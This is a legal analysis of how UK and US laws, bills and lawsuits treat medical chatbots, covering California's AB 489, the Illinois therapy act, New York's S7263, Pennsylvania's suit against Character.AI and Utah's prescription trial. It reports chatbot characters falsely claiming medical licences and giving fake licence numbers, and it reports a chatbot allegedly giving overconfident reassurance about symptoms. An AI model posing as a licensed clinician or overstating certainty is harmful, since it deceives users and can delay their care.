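The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also focuses on purpose. It has said that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model a developer builds, adapts or directs for medical purposes is likely to be one. Under the MHRA's software guidance, a maker can't rely on a statement that its product is not a medical device if it makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. By that test, the maker of an app marketed as able to explain a user's cough couldn't rely on small print saying that the app does not diagnose.

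Being classed as a medical device can have lighter consequences in Great Britain than in the EU. Much stand-alone software falls into Great Britain's class I, for which the maker declares its own compliance without an outside assessment. The MHRA has planned to move riskier software into higher classes. In September 2025 it also set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare to advise on a new framework, and the commission's call for evidence closed in February 2026. A British buyer should ask for the chatbot's test results, because a class I registration doesn't mean that anyone outside the company has checked whether its diagnoses are right.

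## Licensing laws, bans on posing as a clinician, and lawsuits

A chatbot that diagnoses may fall under US state laws on who may practise medicine or use a doctor's title, as well as under device law. Several states have extended these laws to chatbots since 2025. Most of the new rules depend on what a chatbot claims to be or what job it does, not on how certain it sounds.

### Four legal techniques

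A title ban bars a chatbot from claiming a licence or a professional title. A practice ban bars it from doing things only a licensed person may do, such as diagnosing. A disclosure rule requires the company to tell users they are talking to an AI. A right to sue lets an injured user seek damages.

| Technique | Which of the five replies about the cough it reaches |
|---|---|
| Title ban | None as worded, but any of them if the chatbot signs it "Dr Emily" |
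| Practice ban | Both diagnoses, with or without "probably", and perhaps the list of explanations and the advice on urgency |
| Disclosure rule | All five, but it only adds a notice |
| Right to sue | Any reply that injures someone, if the company broke a legal duty |

The first three techniques do not distinguish between "This is probably an ACE-inhibitor cough" and "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough". A title ban would prohibit a chatbot from calling itself Dr Emily even if it said "probably" only when the evidence supported it, but would allow a chatbot that admits to being an AI to tell every user that the tablet is definitely the cause.

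Lawmakers have a practical reason to start by regulating clinical titles, because an official can check a licence number in minutes, whereas proving overconfidence takes many cases with known diagnoses. Bans on unlicensed practice are harder to apply because someone has to decide what counts as diagnosis and what is only information. New York, for example, defines the practice of medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for a disease or physical condition. A doctor who lists possible causes and asks about a recent cold is partway through a diagnosis, but health magazines publish similar lists as general information.

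A right to sue can indirectly limit overconfident claims. If a chatbot told someone with a blood clot that there was nothing to worry about, a jury could treat that certainty as evidence of carelessness.

### California's AB 489

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor approved in October, is a clear example of a title ban. The state already had laws against using words that falsely imply a health care licence. AB 489 makes those laws enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such words in its advertising or functionality. It also bans any "term, letter, or phrase" implying that a licensed human is providing the system's advice or assessments.

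An app that introduces itself as "Dr Emily, your physician" would probably break the rule on titles. Adding "from our medical team" to an automatic reply that no clinician has seen would probably break the rule against implying that a human is involved. The statement "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough. The tablet caused it" breaks neither rule, because the rules cover terms, letters and phrases, not the confident tone from which a user might infer expertise.

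The act has no exception for fiction or for users who ask a chatbot to play a doctor, so a company can't assume role-play is safe. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so 10,000 chatbot replies signed "Dr Emily" could count as 10,000 violations.

Professional licensing boards enforce the act and can ask a court for an injunction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains that their oversight covers both developers and deployers, so a clinic that puts a chatbot on its website could be responsible along with the company that built it. The act doesn't give users a right to sue.

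How much enforcement to expect is unclear. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) supported the bill, but its list of tasks for implementing the law included a newsletter report and, if needed, work on an enforcement code. Since boards can't see private chats, they will probably depend on complaints and on investigators who pose as patients.

California also requires health facilities, with some exemptions, to include a disclaimer and explain how to contact a human when they use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. A hospital whose chatbot discussed the cough using the patient's records might therefore have to tell the patient how to reach staff. That is more useful than a disclaimer alone, but the rule doesn't limit what the chatbot may say about the tablet.

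### Illinois and the therapy laws

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act covers only mental health care, defining therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health.

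Licensed therapists may use AI for appointments, billing and client records, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate with clients therapeutically. They must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session, they must give the client a written explanation and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

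In Google's g-AMIE, the AI interviews the patient and a doctor approves the advice later. A therapist in Illinois couldn't use that design for therapy, because the act forbids AI from interviewing patients as well as from giving unreviewed advice.

None of the five replies about the cough falls under the act, because a cough isn't a mental health condition. But the user might add that worry about the cough keeps them awake and ask whether they have an anxiety disorder. A therapy app that replied "You probably do" would risk violating the act, even if such answers were right as often as "probably" implies.

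How the act applies to a general chatbot is less clear. It exempts public self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer" therapy. The maker of a general chatbot could argue that this exemption covers its product, though a conversation that produces a personal diagnosis looks little like a self-help book. The maker of a product sold as an AI therapist would have little basis for that argument. After a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on the degree of harm. The act itself doesn't give users a right to sue.

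By November 2026, seven states had laws of this kind: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). "Ban" is a loose label. The law firm Dechert groups Nevada's AB 406 and Tennessee's SB 1580 with the Illinois act, but the Nevada and Tennessee laws focus much more on how a company presents its system. Nevada forbids AI providers from representing that a system can provide professional mental health care, and Tennessee forbids them from presenting one as a qualified mental health professional. A company that sells in all seven states has to check each law separately, and removing the word "therapist" may not be enough to comply in Illinois.

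### New York's bill

New York's S7263 began as a practice ban covering medicine, law and about a dozen other professions, but is now mainly a title ban. The original text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would have stopped a company from letting its chatbot give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it. A committee of lawyers supported that version in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), which gives only the committee's view, not the association's.

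New York state senators amended the bill in May 2026, changing almost every part that matters to a chatbot company.

| | Original version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Substantive advice that would be unlicensed practice | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a person |
| Who can go to court | Users | The attorney general |
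| Money at stake | Actual damages, plus legal fees for wilful violations | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| User deliberately gets round the safeguards | No exception | The company isn't liable |
| "You have an ACE-inhibitor cough", with no claim to be a doctor | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

The word "knowingly" could cause disputes. The amended bill treats every operator as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practise medicine, so a company couldn't claim it didn't know that. But the attorney general would apparently still have to show that the company knew about the impersonation. A company that had received complaints about "Dr Emily" and left it running would have a weak defence.

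Both versions require companies to tell users that the chatbot isn't human, in a notice at least as large as the largest text on the website. Giving this notice doesn't protect a company from liability under either version.

Many accounts of the bill are now out of date because they describe the original version. Dechert warned companies about lawsuits from users, which the amended version doesn't provide for, and the essay about the mole criticised the original ban on substantive advice. *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the original, but one provision it noted is still in the bill. A developer that only licenses its technology to another company isn't liable for that company's chatbot.

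The bill isn't law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Rules Committee on June 5, and as of early September the page listed no vote to pass it. If the legislature doesn't pass the bill before the two-year session ends at the close of 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under the state's existing medical practice law rather than waiting for a law about chatbots. The company's Character.AI service lets users create and talk to fictional characters. The medical practice law lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was hurt.

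The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) bases its allegations on one investigator's conversation with a chatbot character. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked, it claimed seven years of practice, a British registration and a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. According to the state, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April, though this figure doesn't measure harm.

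If the account is accurate, Emilie's answer about depression was fairly restrained, since it only raised a possible condition and suggested an assessment. The case is about the false claim to be licensed, and it would be just as strong if every suggestion about depression had been right.

The state's Shapiro Administration asked for a preliminary injunction to stop Character.AI from presenting its characters as licensed medical professionals. The company replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, News From The States reports. That defence is stronger for a clearly fictional character, such as a wizard, than for one that gives a licence number when asked about its licence. A user who reads the disclaimer and then receives a licence number has two conflicting statements, and the licence number is more specific.

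*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes tests by the news organisation Spotlight PA of five other services: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. A reporter chose a ready-made character or, where necessary, wrote a description that produced a doctor, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on all five services gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. The tests show that the services' safeguards failed, but not how often ordinary users meet such claims. Where the reporter had asked for a doctor, a company might also rely on an exception like New York's for users who get round a service's safeguards.

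Makers can run this test cheaply on their own products. After each scripted conversation about the cough, the tester asks "Are you a doctor?", "Are you licensed in my state?" and "What's your licence number?", then repeats the questions after asking the chatbot to play a physician. Software can flag nearly every false answer, so these answers are much easier to check than calibration.

### What the bankruptcy changes

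Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. A filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but Gatti (2024) explains that governments can continue actions that enforce their regulatory powers. Courts have generally allowed suits meant to carry out public policy and paused those meant to protect a government's financial interest. Pennsylvania is requesting an injunction to stop conduct it considers unlawful, so the exception probably covers its request.

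A state still can't assume that its lawsuit is exempt from the pause that bankruptcy puts on litigation. Law360's *Pa. Ch. 7 Judge Pans NJ AG In Remanding 'Ghost Gun' Suit* reports that a bankruptcy judge criticised New Jersey's attorney general for assuming this about her lawsuit against an alleged seller of gun kits. The bankruptcy also doesn't resolve anything about Emilie, because filing for bankruptcy isn't an admission of unlicensed practice.

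The sale of the business matters more to users, because an order against the old company may achieve little if a buyer keeps the same characters running. Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they expect of any buyer. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, their nine conditions include removing characters that pose as therapists, doctors and lawyers. The attorneys general attached Pennsylvania's petition as an exhibit and reserved the right to object to the sale.

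The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) raises a similar concern that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on chats with minors. Character.AI announced in early December that a bidder had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. A buyer that wants to avoid Pennsylvania's claim should remove the chatbots posing as doctors before it takes over.

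### The pastor's suit against OpenAI

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that Scott Winters, the former Florida pastor whose allegations appeared earlier, sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave medical advice without a licence, that this advice was often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that it delayed treatment of his pulmonary embolism. His allegations don't establish what ChatGPT caused.

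To recover damages, Winters has to connect his injury to ChatGPT's replies, whereas Pennsylvania doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. OpenAI could argue that Winters would have waited anyway, or that ChatGPT's early advice to see a doctor was enough.

AB 489 would do little to help Winters because it covers the use of false titles and leaves enforcement to the licensing boards. California also forbids unlicensed people to diagnose or treat, but it is unclear whether that rule applies to a company whose software writes the reply, a case lawmakers didn't have in mind when they wrote it.

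Winters's lawsuit comes closest of these cases to being about overconfidence, because he complains that ChatGPT dismissed his dizziness, not that it pretended to be a doctor. If it had written "this may be harmless, but I can't rule out a clot, so get checked today", he would have had much less to sue over. A court could examine how certain the reassurance was and whether OpenAI had reason to know that such replies were unreliable. But a judgment about one man's chats wouldn't set a standard for calibration.

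### The AMA's proposals and the objections

In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress to require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, ban them from presenting themselves as licensed clinicians, and prohibit them from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions without regulatory review. The AMA believes a company shouldn't be able to avoid that review by adding a disclaimer.

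The point about disclaimers is sound, for the same reason that small print shouldn't determine whether a product is a medical device. But review would reduce overconfidence only if the reviewers measured it. The AMA also has an interest in where the line is drawn, because its members compete with these products for some of the same patients.

Critics object most to rules on what a chatbot may discuss. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, argued against New York's original bill in *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). His examples concern legal advice, but the same wording in the bill also covered medicine.

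He first objects that the bill was vague. It didn't define "substantive" or say whether a company "permits" a reply by failing to prevent it, by being careless, or only by knowing about it. A court would also have had to decide whether the chatbot would have broken a licensing law if it were a person. In the cough example, a cautious company might have removed the list of possible explanations along with the diagnosis, because it couldn't tell whether the bill allowed the list.

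Roberts therefore argues that companies would disable useful features to avoid lawsuits, and that people who can't afford a professional would lose the most. The strength of this argument depends on what those people would do instead, as discussed earlier. He also points out that the bill treated a tool supervised by a professional the same as one sold directly to the public.

He goes too far in arguing that the exemption for developers who license their technology would protect the makers of models such as ChatGPT. The exemption would protect OpenAI when another company builds a chatbot on its model, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would have been responsible for it.

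The free-speech objection is strongest against a practice ban. When a chatbot only produces text, a rule against certain medical answers restricts information that adults have asked for. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to give speech less protection merely because professionals deliver it, though it accepted that states can regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. Courts have not settled whether a personal diagnosis from software counts as speech or conduct, or whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept Character.AI's argument that its chatbot's output is protected, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death.

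Title bans are easier to defend in court, because states have long been able to punish false commercial claims that mislead consumers. Roberts himself proposes a narrow law against false claims of a licence, false claims of human review and misleading use of protected titles. AB 489 does roughly that, and New York's amended bill moved towards it two months after his article. But such a narrow law does not cover a chatbot that discloses that it is an AI and then gives a confident wrong diagnosis.

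### Utah's supervised trial

Utah, by contrast, has let an AI perform a licensed act under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a health company whose system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes riskier ones such as controlled painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each one.

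Renewing a prescription is a narrower task than diagnosing a new symptom because a clinician has already chosen the medicine, but it still requires judgement. If the user with the cough asks for more ACE-inhibitor tablets, the system should ask about side effects and pass the case to a clinician. Renewing automatically could prolong the cough, while refusing could leave the user's blood pressure uncontrolled.

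Checking 250 renewals catches common errors but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no mistakes in a class, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are and how often human prescribers make them.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial because it considered the risk to patients too great. The dispute is partly about who decides, since the state's AI office can relax rules for an experiment but the board is responsible for the standards of medical practice. A trial like this could produce evidence that a ban can't, provided the state publishes the errors as well as the number of renewals and someone independent checks them.

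### Whether federal action overrides state law

Federal action had not overridden these state laws by November 2026, when Ruder still listed seven state bans. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, some states could also lose federal broadband money.

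An executive order can't repeal a state law, which stays in force until the state repeals it, a court blocks it or Congress validly overrides it. Companies should therefore plan to comply with AB 489 and the therapy laws, while watching for lawsuits against particular states. General laws on medical licences and consumer fraud, such as the one Pennsylvania used, are harder to challenge as AI regulation because they apply to people too.

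Federal device law could override some state rules in future, because it bars states from adding certain requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court used that provision to block injury claims over a device with full premarket approval. Makers of devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route generally get much less protection. OpenAI can't use this defence against Winters while it maintains that ChatGPT isn't a medical device.
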